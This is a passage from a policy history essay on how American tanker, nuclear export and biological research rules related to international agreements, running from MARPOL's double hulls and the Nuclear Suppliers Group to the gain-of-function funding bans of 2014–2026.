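| New tankers | Double hull if ordered from June 1990 | Double hull or equivalent if ordered from July 1993 |
| Alternative designs | None | A mid-deck tanker, or another design the IMO considers as safe |
| Existing single-hull tankers | Many barred at 23 or 25 years of age | Retired or converted at 30 years; older designs need extra protection at 25 |
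| End of the single hull | 2010 for most ships, 2015 for the rest | 2023 at the latest |

A mid-deck tanker has a horizontal deck across its cargo tanks. The deck keeps the pressure of the oil at the bottom low, so if the ship runs aground, water comes in before much oil gets out. The Coast Guard told Congress in December 1992 that it had found no design as good as the double hull at preventing spills in groundings.

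The United States had proposed the international rule but did not agree to be bound by it. Its delegates reserved their position at the vote, and in December 1992 it notified the IMO that neither regulation would apply to it without its express approval. It had to give notice because amendments to MARPOL bind every member that does not object in time. Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol work in much the same way, except that countries cannot opt out. When the IMO revised the schedule in 2001, the United States filed a similar declaration, as MarineLink reported, and kept its own act as the standard for ships entering American waters.

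This disagreement mattered less than it might have, because both sets of rules specified the same dimensions for a double hull. A tanker built to them could trade anywhere, while a mid-deck tanker could not unload in an American port. The extra cost was also bearable. The National Research Council estimated that a double hull added 9 to 17 percent to a ship's price and 5 to 13 percent to its running costs, or about 10 cents per barrel of oil.

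The American law could not have removed single-hull tankers from the seas by itself. A tanker built with a double hull for American ports has one wherever it sails, but an owner with many ships can send the old single-hull ones to countries with laxer rules. MARPOL closed off this option by requiring single-hull tankers in international trade to retire at 30 years. Its members must also apply the convention to visiting ships from non-member countries, so an owner gains little by registering a ship outside it. The Montreal Protocol's trade clause similarly reduces the advantage of staying outside the treaty.

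The international age limit also filled a gap in the American one. Congress had allowed large single-hull tankers to keep unloading offshore until 2015. According to the National Research Council, this exemption had "virtually nullified" the American age limit for the biggest tankers if they left some space in their cargo tanks to reduce the pressure of the oil. MARPOL's 30-year limit was often the effective one for these ships.

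Double-hull tankers made up 4 percent of the world fleet in 1990 and 10 percent in 1994. The tanker owners' association Intertanko later put the share at 22 percent in 1997 and 51 percent at the end of 2002, and forecast 81 percent for 2010. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2002) reproduced these figures. The increase to 1994 is the best evidence of what the American law did on its own, because MARPOL's rule covered only tankers ordered from July 1993 and so applied to almost none delivered by the end of 1994. Some owners may have built double hulls early because they expected the MARPOL rule, but they had to satisfy the American rule from 1990.

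### Europe acts first

In December 1999 the tanker *Erika* caused a severe oil spill off Brittany. Three months later the European Commission proposed barring single-hull tankers from EU ports by 2005 for the oldest type, 2010 for a newer type and 2015 for smaller ships. Negotiations in the EU and at the IMO weakened the timetable to 2007 for the oldest type and 2015 for the rest. The IMO adopted this timetable in April 2001, and the EU made it EU law in February 2002.

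In November 2002 the *Prestige* sank off Spain with 77,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. The ship was 26 years old and, like the *Erika*, had a single hull. Under the new timetable it could have kept sailing until 2005. The European Commission returned to its original dates, and for the middle group it cited the American deadline of 2010. It noted that trade to and from EU ports accounted for about 28 percent of the world's tanker trade. The EU regulation took effect on 21 October 2003 and immediately barred single-hull tankers carrying heavy oil from European ports.

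William O'Neil, the head of the IMO, objected two days later that shipping needs global standards. He pointed out that the IMO had responded successfully to the *Erika* and had already called a special meeting for December on the EU's proposals (Maritime Reporter, *EU Single-Hull Phase-Out Elicits IMO Scorn*, 2003). Despite his objection, IMO members used that meeting to adopt much the same rules for the whole world fleet, including a ban on carrying heavy oil in single-hull tankers by April 2005. The European Commission (2003) welcomed the decision as closing the gap with the EU's own rules.

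O'Neil was right that the IMO was going to act anyway, but it is unclear how strictly it would have acted. In 2001 the EU negotiated before it legislated, and the Commission got later dates than it wanted. When the EU legislated first in 2003, the IMO matched most of its rules within seven weeks. The change of method doesn't fully explain the different result, because the second spill had made governments more willing to act. The EU also wanted to be part of the international rule, and its 2003 regulation named a matching amendment to MARPOL as a goal.

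### Why owners installed the equipment

A rule that governments accept may still do little if shipping companies ignore it, as the fishing treaties showed. MARPOL both limited how much oil ships could discharge and required equipment to prevent discharges. Mitchell's *Regime Design Matters* compared compliance with the two rules and found it was "dramatically higher" for the equipment requirement. Both rules applied to the same countries in the same years, and both gave the industry strong economic reasons to cheat, so the difference had to come from the design of the rules.

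In theory, the discharge limits were the better policy. Within 50 miles of a coast, a tanker could release only water with no visible oil. Farther out, it could release up to 60 litres of oil per mile and up to 1/15,000 of its cargo capacity per ballast voyage. Full compliance would have eliminated nearly all deliberate oil pollution from tankers, and it could have saved money. Careful handling kept about $17,000 worth of oil on board per voyage, while segregated tanks added $1,500 to the cost. But the oil often belonged to an oil company rather than to the ship's independent owner, so the oil company got the saving.

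Enforcing the limits was hard. Patrols had to catch a ship in the act, and outside coastal waters only the country where the ship was registered could prosecute. Inspectors at a loading port could infer a violation when a tanker arrived with suspiciously clean tanks, but they worked for oil-exporting countries, which presumably cared less about the pollution than importers did. The *PSC Guidelines for MARPOL Annex I*, instructions for port inspectors published by RISK4SEA, state that the evidence sent to the country of registration is often inadequate for a prosecution.

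An inspector in any port can find that a ballast tank is missing and detain the ship. Inspectors rarely had to do this, because an owner who wanted to cheat first needed a shipyard to build an illegal ship and a classification society, one of the private bodies that certify ships, to approve it. A captain, however, could pump oil overboard at night without anyone's approval. Mitchell therefore argues that the equipment rule succeeded by preventing violations, while the discharge rule could only try to deter them. The equipment rule also cost governments little to enforce, because it relied on existing inspections and surveys.

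Washing tanks with crude oil recovers some of the cargo, so a few owners might have installed that equipment without being required to. Segregated ballast tanks are a harder test of whether the rules changed what owners did, because the tanks were expensive and gave owners no economic benefit. The result is strong evidence that verification affects compliance. It is weaker evidence about whether governments will join a regime, since they had accepted both kinds of rule.

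Enforcement also didn't require an international inspectorate. According to the National Research Council, port authorities in Europe, the Americas and Australia carried out more than 40,000 ship inspections in 1994. They shared their findings through regional agreements, and China and Russia belonged to the Asia-Pacific agreement. Importing countries, which had the most to lose from a spill, could inspect the ships without relying on reports from the owner's government.

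Crews still break the discharge rules. In 2023 an American court fined a Norwegian company $1.5 million after one of its tankers dumped oily water off Togo, as MarineLink's *Clipper Shipping Convicted of Dumping Violations in the US* (2023) reported. The company admitted that the discharges were left out of the ship's oil record book, which inspectors can examine in port.

A ship can comply with equipment rules and still be badly designed. More than half of the double-hull tankers under 160,000 tons had cargo tanks that ran the full width of the ship. The National Research Council calculated that in an accident these tankers would lose about twice as much oil on average as double-hull tankers with a dividing wall. Some could also become unstable while loading. The council criticised the United States for requiring double hulls without leading the work on technical standards, and the IMO acted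 on stability before the United States did.

### Spills or laws

Each of these changes followed a spill, so governments may have been reacting to the same disasters, and the American laws may have made little difference. The spills explain much of the timing. Congress required double hulls only after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, and the EU began its phase-outs after oil washed up on its own shores.

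Other governments refused a double hull in 1978 but accepted one in 1992. The important difference was that the United States had stopped proposing a second hull and started requiring one, so shipping countries could no longer avoid it by offering something cheaper. Accidents do not explain the change, because the 1978 refusal also followed a series of them. A month after the London conference, the *Amoco Cadiz* ran aground off Brittany, yet no international double-hull rule followed. It lost about six times as much oil as the *Exxon Valdez* later did, and the *Exxon Valdez* polluted only American waters.

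Better evidence might instead have persuaded governments. A 1991 National Research Council study concluded that double hulls would reduce spills, and it may have helped. But governments had almost no practical experience to go on. Oil spills in American waters declined between 1991 and 1995, but the council attributed this to stricter inspections and shipowners' fear of liability rather than to double hulls, because no single-hull tanker had to retire before 1995.

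American influence is therefore clearest in the 1992 amendments. It is much weaker in the European phase-outs, which followed European spills and relied on access to European ports. The United States supplied a precedent and the 2010 deadline for those phase-outs.

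## American conditions on nuclear exports and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

American tanker rules mattered abroad because shipowners wanted to use American ports, but in nuclear trade the United States had influence as a seller. In the early 1970s its companies supplied most of the reactors that non-communist countries imported, and its government had a monopoly on enriching the uranium that fuelled them. In 1978 Congress used this position to demand more of buyers than any treaty required. The other main suppliers did not all make the same demand until 1992.

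### The rule and the inspectors

A country that buys a power reactor also acquires material and skills that could help it build a bomb. Suppliers therefore usually insist on safeguards, a system of accounting and inspections run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under the older practice, inspectors could check only the plant and fuel that the supplier had sold, so the buyer could build a second plant and keep them out. Full-scope safeguards cover all the nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities, wherever it came from.

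India showed the danger of nuclear exports in May 1974, when it exploded a device containing plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied without safeguards. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 required members without nuclear weapons to accept full-scope safeguards, but it still let any member sell nuclear goods to countries outside the treaty, such as India, as long as the IAEA inspected the goods.

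The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of March 1978 (*Public Law 95-242*) bars American sales of reactors, nuclear material and sensitive technology to any non-nuclear-weapon state unless the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects all of that state's peaceful nuclear activities. In return, the act promised a reliable supply of fuel to countries with sound non-proliferation policies. India counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state because it first tested a nuclear device after the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 1967 cut-off date. The president can waive the rule, which is now in the U.S. Code under *Additional export criterion and procedures*, but Congress can overturn the waiver.

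Congress's audit office, then called the General Accounting Office, reviewed the law in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act Of 1978 Should Be Selectively Modified* (1981). It explained that officials only had to establish that a buyer had no uninspected plants at the time of the export. The buyer did not have to promise anything about the future.

The World Nuclear Association's *Safeguards to Prevent Nuclear Proliferation* describes the IAEA's work as regular inspections of civil plants and audits of the material that moves through them. Each government declares what it holds. Inspectors count and measure the material, and between visits they rely on seals and cameras. For each plant they calculate:

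missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

At a reactor, where fuel comes in pieces that inspectors can count, the amount of material unaccounted for should be zero. At a plant that handles plutonium as a liquid or powder, measurement errors make this figure uncertain. If such a plant processes 800 kilograms of plutonium a year and inspectors can measure the flow only to within 1 percent, they can't rule out a loss of 8 kilograms, which the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb. The calculation also doesn't cover material that a government never declared.

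Because the inspectorate already existed, Congress did not have to create one or ask foreign governments to admit American officials. By 1981, 112 states without nuclear weapons had joined the treaty, and GAO found that most of America's nuclear partners met the new condition just by belonging to it. The condition burdened only a few countries outside the treaty, including India, Argentina and South Africa, and companies that wanted to sell to them.

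### Why other suppliers refused

Some countries adopted the condition before the United States did. Canada adopted it in 1976, Australia and Sweden in 1977, and the United States, Poland and Czechoslovakia in 1978, according to *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (1993) by Tadeusz Strulak, the Polish diplomat who chaired the suppliers' 1992 meeting.

The largest exporters had already argued in private about requiring full-scope safeguards. After the Indian test, the American secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, brought together seven of them, including France, West Germany and the Soviet Union, in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, follows the talks through British archives. In September 1975 British officials believed that four of the seven favoured full-scope safeguards and that two more would agree if France did. But France had not signed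 the NPT and considered export rules based on it discriminatory. The British suggested a compromise in which inspected material would "contaminate" any plant it passed through, so that the plant too would come under inspection, but this also failed. In 1977 the group, which by then had fifteen members, agreed on guidelines that required inspection only of what a supplier sold.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group then stopped meeting for more than thirteen years. France worried that further meetings would anger developing countries, and the Carter administration mainly wanted to stop reprocessing, the extraction of plutonium from used fuel, which it took to a separate international study. Joseph Nye, the official in charge, later told Stewart that the study had put off full-scope safeguards indefinitely. Congress made those safeguards a condition of American exports just as the one body that could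 have spread the condition to other suppliers stopped meeting. GAO noted that the administration never asked for the group to reconvene.

Foreign governments reacted more negatively to the law than American officials had expected. They called it unilateral and retroactive, and some suspected that the United States wanted to slow their technology while its own caught up. At the 1980 conference to review the NPT, the United States failed to win an endorsement of full-scope safeguards as a condition of supply.

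Meanwhile, Pakistan was buying parts for uranium centrifuges in Europe. As early as 1976, Britain knew that Pakistan might be looking for inverters, which control the speed of electric motors and have many ordinary uses. Britain had no suppliers' meeting where it could raise the issue, so it controlled its own inverter exports and approached other manufacturing countries one at a time. Pakistan had working centrifuges by 1978. Full-scope safeguards would not have stopped these purchases, because the suppliers' list did not include inverters. Regular meetings, however, might have led to earlier controls on such goods.

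### Lost sales and a shrinking share

GAO's yearly figures for reactor exports to non-communist countries show how quickly the American position weakened:

| Period | Reactors from American companies | Reactors from others | Total capacity (megawatts) | American share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–1973 | 24 | 5 | 24,943 | 86% |
| 1974–1977 | 16 | 18 | 34,398 | 45% |
| 1978–1980 | 4 | 8 | 9,775 | 39% |

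Most of the decline came before the law. In 1977, the year before Congress passed it, American companies won none of the five export orders. French and German companies had learned to build reactors partly under American licences, and then competed with the companies that had licensed them.

Enrichment followed a similar course. In 1974 the United States ran short of capacity and stopped taking new orders for four years. This commercial decision did much to convince customers that they needed another source. It was one reason Brazil turned to West Germany in 1975, in a deal that included enrichment and reprocessing technology. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany were developing a joint enrichment company, France was planning a commercial plant to be owned jointly by several countries, and the Soviet Union was selling to Western Europe. GAO expected that by the mid-1980s foreign plants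 could meet all the foreign demand then under contract to the United States. Because a surplus was expected, the law's promise of reliable fuel offered customers little.

Some losses can be linked to the law more directly. Combustion Engineering, an American company, was a leading candidate to supply a reactor vessel and other parts to Argentina, which had not accepted full-scope safeguards. While the American and Argentine governments looked for a way around this, a German company won the contract, worth an estimated $60 million. South Korea bought four reactors from Westinghouse after the law passed, but insisted on the right to cancel if export licences came late. In November 1980 it ordered two from France, and State Department officials thought that American non-proliferation policies had contributed somewhat to the choice. GAO concluded that the law put American companies at some disadvantage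 but that nobody could measure how much. Each lost order did more damage because world demand was collapsing at the same time.

The United States also tried cutting off nuclear exports to its allies. The law gave the European Community's nuclear agency, Euratom, 30 days to agree to renegotiate its agreement with the United States, mainly to add an American veto over reprocessing. When the deadline passed in April 1978, American regulators stopped issuing export licences for the whole Community. They resumed in July, after Euratom said it was ready for "discussions". Three years later Euratom had still not renegotiated the agreement, and the president kept extending its exemption.

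### Fuel for Tarapur

The hardest case for the law was a power station at Tarapur, north of Bombay. American companies had helped build it under a 1963 agreement that promised fuel until 1993. The IAEA inspected Tarapur, but India refused to let the agency inspect some of its other plants. India thought the United States was breaking a contract by adding a condition fifteen years into the agreement.

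In June 1980, Carter told Congress that he was authorising the export of 39,718 kilograms of enriched uranium for the station (Carter 1980, *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India*). His administration argued that the condition did not yet apply because India had asked for the fuel before the deadline. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which issues the licences, disagreed. The House voted against the export by 298 to 98, but the Senate upheld it by 48 to 46 after Carter had telephoned half a dozen senators, according to ThePrint. Soviet troops had entered Afghanistan six months earlier, and Carter did not want to push India closer to Moscow.

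The conference paper *Not Much beyond "Carterpuri"* reports that by late 1979 American officials had already settled on France as the replacement supplier of fuel for India's Tarapur plant. In the Rajya Sabha, India's upper house, members asked about a decision to that effect taken during the prime minister's visit to Washington (*Supply of Nuclear fuel for the Tarapur Atomic Power Plant*, 1982). The United States thus kept to the letter of its law by helping India buy from France, which had no similar law. Pakistan, under American pressure over its own nuclear programme, had complained that India went on receiving American fuel after exploding a bomb.

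### What changed by 1992

Japan adopted the condition in 1989 and Germany in 1990. Japan's reasons are unclear, but it had little to lose. In 1981 GAO still described it only as a potential exporter of reactors.

Germany had been the more serious obstacle, and two things had changed there. The first was that scandals over German exports had made strict rules popular. Krause (2005), in *German Nuclear Export Policy and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, describes the uproar after the discovery in 1988 that a German company had supplied a chemical weapons plant at Rabta in Libya. The involvement of German companies in Iraq's weapons programmes caused another. Germany tightened its export laws in 1989 and again in 1992. The scandals were mostly about equipment with civilian uses rather than reactors, so they do not explain this particular rule.

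The other change was that orders for nuclear plants fell considerably around the world after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. According to the archive summary *Page 37 from FCO 177-779* (2023), a German official who told Britain about the planned change before the 1990 NPT conference expected it to have little effect. He pointed out that Germany already attached strict safeguards to its sales.

This fits Strulak's account of the long delay. He blames some suppliers' commercial interests, not the Cold War, since both blocs belonged to the group and countries from both had tried to revive it. By 1992 there was less trade to protect, and fewer customers would refuse the condition. South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991, and Argentina and Brazil agreed to full inspection that December. The main countries with significant nuclear programmes that still refused were India, Pakistan and Israel.

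France's change of policy removed the last important objection. By March 1991 it had told other governments it was ready to accept the condition, and it joined the NPT in August 1992. Stewart connects the shift to Iraq and to the end of the Cold War, which made de Gaulle's policy of standing apart look outdated. Britain announced its own adoption of the condition on 24 September 1991 (Hansard, 1991). The following month, Germany proposed writing the condition into the group's guidelines, with Australia's support, according to *Pages 43 from FCO 177-96* (2023), a summary of another British file.

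The group met again in The Hague in March 1991 and adopted the condition in Warsaw on 3 April 1992. The IAEA's *Statement on Full-Scope Safeguards* (1992) gives the text, which is little more than a page long because it can refer to an agreement with the IAEA. The condition exempted existing contracts and, in exceptional cases, supplies essential to the safe operation of existing plants. Members added it to their guidelines in 1993, and the 1995 NPT conference endorsed it.

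Iraq's secret weapons programme probably had more influence on when the suppliers adopted the full-scope safeguards rule than on what the rule required. It gave them an urgent reason to meet, and Strulak considers the Gulf War a major factor in the group's revival. But Iraq belonged to the NPT and had accepted full-scope safeguards, so it would have met the American condition. It had evaded inspectors by not declaring its work and had bought much of its equipment as ordinary industrial goods. The direct responses were a new list of some 65 dual-use items, also adopted in Warsaw, and reforms to help inspectors look for undeclared activity. France, Germany and Japan had already moved towards full-scope safeguards before inspectors uncovered most of the Iraqi programme later in 1991.

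American diplomacy deserves credit for creating the group and keeping the condition on the agenda, but it is much harder to argue that it changed the other suppliers' minds. *Whack-A-Mole* (Sarkar, 2018) finds that Ford and Carter had only partial success in restraining French and West German exports, and that the countries that had held out accepted the condition a decade later for their own reasons. Since Canada, Australia and Sweden had acted before Congress, the group might well have reached the same rule at about the same time without the American law.

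### The exemption for India

In July 2005 President George W. Bush agreed to seek full civil nuclear trade with India, which had tested nuclear weapons again in 1998 and still refused full-scope safeguards. The administration wanted India as a strategic partner, partly to balance China. Congress changed the law in 2006 to allow an exemption, on condition that the Nuclear Suppliers Group also agreed to one. In September 2008 the group's 45 members approved an exemption by consensus, after several smaller countries had objected. India promised to continue its voluntary halt to testing and to open 14 of its 22 power reactors to inspection, but kept its military plants closed to inspectors.

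The United States had exempted India from a rule that India's own nuclear test had prompted. Defenders of the deal argued that inspecting 14 reactors was better than inspecting the few then open to inspection, and that three decades of refusing to trade had not changed India's position. Critics replied that India had obtained the main commercial benefit of the NPT without joining it, and that this weakened the case for other countries to accept the treaty's limits.

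Carter had needed only the Senate's support over Tarapur in 1980, but in 2008 the United States needed the consent of 44 other governments, because it had helped turn its own export condition into an international one. Their consent also opened the Indian market to other suppliers, and France signed a nuclear agreement with India ten days before the United States did.

The rule survived for other countries, but under some strain. China joined the group in 2004 and later built more reactors in Pakistan, saying an older agreement covered them. Most members did not accept this, but the group had no way to punish a member. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that the group has also turned down applications from India and Pakistan because neither belongs to the NPT.

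### What supplier leverage could obtain

The American condition worked best on buyers who had little reason to refuse it. It could also restrain companies that depended on American technology. Krause says the 1978 law made it almost impossible for foreign users of American licences or fuel to export enrichment and reprocessing plants, and that the German government never again encouraged such sales outside the Western world. But the condition did not persuade India to open its plants to inspection, and it could not force France or Germany to turn away customers.

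A supplier's power to impose a condition depends less on its market share than on how much more a buyer would have to pay, or how much longer it would have to wait, to get the same thing elsewhere without the condition. One rival with spare capacity can reduce the extra expense and delay to almost nothing, even if the first supplier still has most of the market. Refusing to sell also encourages such rivals, which has been a risk of American controls on advanced AI chips since 2022. Rival nuclear suppliers were already growing when Congress acted. Congress would have had more bargaining power around 1970, before France and Germany had export industries to protect, but India had not yet tested a bomb and few people in Washington saw the need.

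An agreement among suppliers can restore some of the lost leverage. Down To Earth's *France stops supply of uranium* (1993) reported that France, after accepting the common condition, decided to stop fuelling Tarapur when its contract ended in October 1993. Both countries that had supplied the station were now refusing to do so. But in 1994 Russia agreed to supply India with enriched uranium and a new nuclear power plant, although it too had accepted the condition in Warsaw two years earlier.

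## American limits on biological weapons and on risky virus research

Congress could make nuclear exports conditional on inspections because an international inspectorate already existed. Biology has no such body, and the United States has twice adopted limits on it without any way to check on other states. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons. Two and a half years later the Soviet Union, Britain and many other countries signed a treaty against them, which the Soviet Union then violated on an enormous scale. In October 2014 the American government stopped paying for some experiments that make viruses more dangerous. No other government appears to have adopted a similar pause.

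### A weapon the United States could spare

Nixon's decision came out of a review that his defence secretary, Melvin Laird, requested in April 1969. Laird expected growing criticism of the chemical and biological programmes, which the Vietnam War had made a political issue. Declassified documents in Wampler's (2001) *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* show that by mid-November both Laird and State Department officials favoured keeping only defensive research. The president's science advisers had gone further and recommended destroying the stocks, which included over 200 pounds of anthrax.

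Officials doubted that biological weapons would be much use in a war. Germs take days to make anyone ill, so they can't stop an advancing army, and wind and sunlight affect how many people they reach. A contagious disease could also spread back to the attacker's own troops. The United States also didn't need biological weapons to deter a biological attack. Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire that the country would respond to such an attack with nuclear weapons.

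Another concern was that other countries would acquire biological weapons. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger, gave Kissinger papers arguing that the weapons were risky, of little use to the United States, and cheap enough for many other countries to acquire. An often repeated estimate from 1969 put the cost of causing heavy civilian casualties over a square kilometre at about $800 with nuclear weapons and $1 with biological weapons. The United States already had nuclear weapons, so it had little to gain from a cheap alternative that poorer countries could copy, and its own research was showing those countries that the alternative worked.

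Nixon ended the biological weapons programme just as it was reaching fruition after 25 years, according to *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of Ed Regis's history of the programme. In 1964 a retired general who had run it claimed that spraying brucellosis bacteria over the Soviet Union could stop an invasion of Western Europe. The view that the weapons had little value was therefore a judgement by the president and his advisers, and other governments could judge differently.

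Nixon kept chemical weapons, which his forces valued more than biological ones. His written order, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, ruled out only the first use of lethal and incapacitating chemical weapons, so the United States could keep them for retaliation. It also exempted tear gas and herbicides, which American troops were using in Vietnam. Governments did not conclude a treaty banning chemical weapons until 1993.

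### A British draft and a Soviet change of mind

The treaty on biological weapons began as a British idea. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but it let states possess them, and many had reserved the right to retaliate in kind. In 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons separately, because agreement on them looked easier, and in the summer of 1969 it presented a draft treaty to the disarmament conference in Geneva. The Soviet Union wanted a single ban on both kinds of weapon and argued that a separate treaty would make chemical weapons look acceptable.

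These proposals put pressure on Washington before it began pressing other countries. The State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* summarises a warning to Kissinger from Charles Yost, the American ambassador to the United Nations, that his delegation would be in considerable difficulty if the United States still had no settled position. When Nixon announced his decision on 25 November, he also supported the aims of the British draft. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce.

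In March 1971 the Soviet Union dropped its demand for a combined ban on chemical and biological weapons and offered a draft on biological weapons alone. By August the United States and the Soviet Union had submitted identical texts. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members may never develop, produce or stockpile biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes.

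The convention has no inspectors. Britain had wanted the UN secretary-general to investigate alleged attacks, but under the final text a member that suspects another can only consult it or complain to the Security Council. The Soviet Union, like the other permanent members, could veto an investigation there.

Britain's draft probably would not have become a treaty without Nixon's decision. Britain could not bring in the superpowers by itself, and the United States was unlikely to sign away a programme it still wanted. Once Nixon had given up the programme, the treaty required almost nothing more of his government. His decision also left the Soviet Union to choose between a biological treaty and no treaty, since the United States was clearly keeping its chemical weapons. But the Soviet Union changed its position sixteen months after Nixon's announcement, so other causes may have contributed,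 and the Soviet reasons remain unclear.

The renunciation might also have stayed a national policy if Britain had not already drafted a treaty. The State Department's historians say that Nixon meant his announcement to prepare the way for Senate approval of the Geneva Protocol and a new convention. The Senate approved neither until December 1974. No trade was at stake, so the size of the American market cannot explain why other countries signed.

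### What the Soviet Union did after signing

The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three depositary governments, but it expanded its weapons programme in the years after signing. Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that made medicines and vaccines. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons.

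In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. Wampler calls it the deadliest accident in any biological weapons programme of the Cold War. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States asked for an explanation in 1980 but had no right to visit the city. American scientists disagreed about the Soviet account, which Meselson found plausible.

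In the spring of 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that Russia had inherited an offensive programme and that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Meselson then led a team to Sverdlovsk that used interviews and gravestones to work out where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory. Sheep and cattle had died farther along the same line, and the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April.

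As with CFC-11, the physical evidence contradicted the official reports. But CFC-11 drifted through the air to monitors, whereas a germ laboratory that has no accidents may leave nothing for outsiders to detect. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet programme mainly from Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist who defected to Britain in 1989. In September 1992, Russia agreed to let American and British experts visit its laboratories. The experts saw some of the civilian laboratories, but Russia never opened the military ones.

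Soviet leaders may have believed that the Americans were cheating too. Wampler notes that the CIA secretly kept 100 grams of anthrax and samples of smallpox and other agents in violation of Nixon's order. Senators exposed this in 1975, after the Soviet expansion had begun, so the exposure can only have confirmed an existing suspicion. Nixon's order also allowed research into offensive uses where defence required it, and a foreign intelligence service could not easily tell such research from a weapons programme.

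The absence of inspectors probably made it easier for the Soviet Union to sign, because it could do so without stopping its weapons programme. The Soviet record is strong evidence that a limit on a dangerous technology needs verification to hold. The American and British governments kept this one for decades without inspections, but they had already decided that the weapons were not worth having, and most other members had never had a programme to give up.

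### The failed inspection protocol

Nuclear inspectors can check the material in a plant against its records, but this method does not work for microbes because they multiply. A technician can remove a few drops of anthrax culture without leaving a measurable gap, then grow as much as a fermenter will hold. The same fermenter may also make vaccines, so an inspector has to judge what the laboratory's staff intend to do with it.

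From 1995 the convention's members negotiated a protocol that would have required states to declare their most relevant laboratories and accept visits to them. It would also have allowed investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the administration of George W. Bush rejected the draft. According to Wampler, the administration said the measures could not establish whether a state was complying, could hamper American defence research, and could expose companies' confidential information.

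The doubt about catching violators was reasonable for a small, well-hidden laboratory but weaker for a programme like the Soviet one, whose factories and huge staff would have been hard to explain to inspectors. American chemical companies had also accepted inspections under the 1993 treaty on chemical weapons. The concern about defensive research became easier to understand that September, when journalists at the *New York Times* revealed that American agencies had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomb to study it. Inspectors would have had great difficulty telling this model from a forbidden weapon.

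The negotiators worked by consensus, and they gave up after the American refusal. The convention still has no inspectorate.

### A pause on virus research

The convention lets members do almost any research with a peaceful purpose, including gain-of-function research, which gives a microbe new abilities. In 2011 two teams, one in Rotterdam and one in Wisconsin, announced that they had made forms of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could pass between ferrets through the air. The teams wanted to learn whether the virus could start a human pandemic, but critics feared that an accident or someone copying the work would cause one.

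Researchers called the first halt voluntarily, to give the community time to discuss the risks, and resumed work in January 2013, as Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research*. The halt applied across borders without any government's help because the small group of scientists who signed it came from most of the field's leading laboratories. But they intended it to be short, and it covered only research on the transmission of one virus.

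In the summer of 2014, a mistake at an American government laboratory exposed dozens of staff to possibly live anthrax. That October, the White House paused new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air, and asked scientists with other funding to stop too. The pause halted 21 projects, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, later let ten continue.

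In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with a review of each proposed experiment. Lynn Klotz and Greg Koblentz, who belong to a scientists' working group at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the new review's principles were reasonable but its procedures could be stronger. Later presidents extended the rules and then returned to stopping research outright.

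| Date | American measure | Effect on research abroad |
|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | Pause on new funding for experiments that strengthen influenza, SARS or MERS viruses | Covers foreign laboratories that use American grants |
| December 2017 | Review of each such experiment before funding | Covers foreign laboratories that use American grants |
| May 2024 | Review of a wider range of experiments | No American funding for the riskiest work in seven countries |
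| May 2025 | Suspension of funding until a new policy is ready | Funding ends in China, Iran and countries with weak oversight |
| July 2026 | Ban on funding for experiments with any of seven dangerous results | Limits of 2025 continue; other countries asked to end the research |

The Covid-19 pandemic led to the later changes. The NIH had funded EcoHealth Alliance, an American organisation that passed money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology for research on bat coronaviruses. In 2016 the NIH decided that the pause did not cover this work. Scientists still disagree about the origin of the pandemic, but the Trump administration blames a leak from a Chinese laboratory.

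The 2024 policy had already barred American money for the riskiest experiments in China. It also barred money for them in North Korea, Iran, Russia, Cuba, Syria and Venezuela, according to West and Bohn's *NIH's Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research* (2025). *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (University of Nebraska Medical Center, 2024) describes the policy as narrower than an earlier proposal. President Trump issued his order on 5 May 2025, a day before the policy was due to take effect. The order also called for a strategy on privately funded research, according to Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025).

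The order gave officials 120 days to write a replacement, but they took more than fourteen months. Meanwhile, the NIH suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, as the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) reported in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Scientists objected that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable.

### The ban of July 2026

The new rules, in the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), apply to any pathogen instead of a fixed list. An experiment loses federal funding if it is capable of seriously harming society and it aims at, achieves or carries a substantial risk of one of seven results, such as making a microbe more harmful, helping it spread or resist treatment, or reviving an extinct one. If an experiment merely might meet this definition, an independent board reviews it first. A scientist or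 university that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

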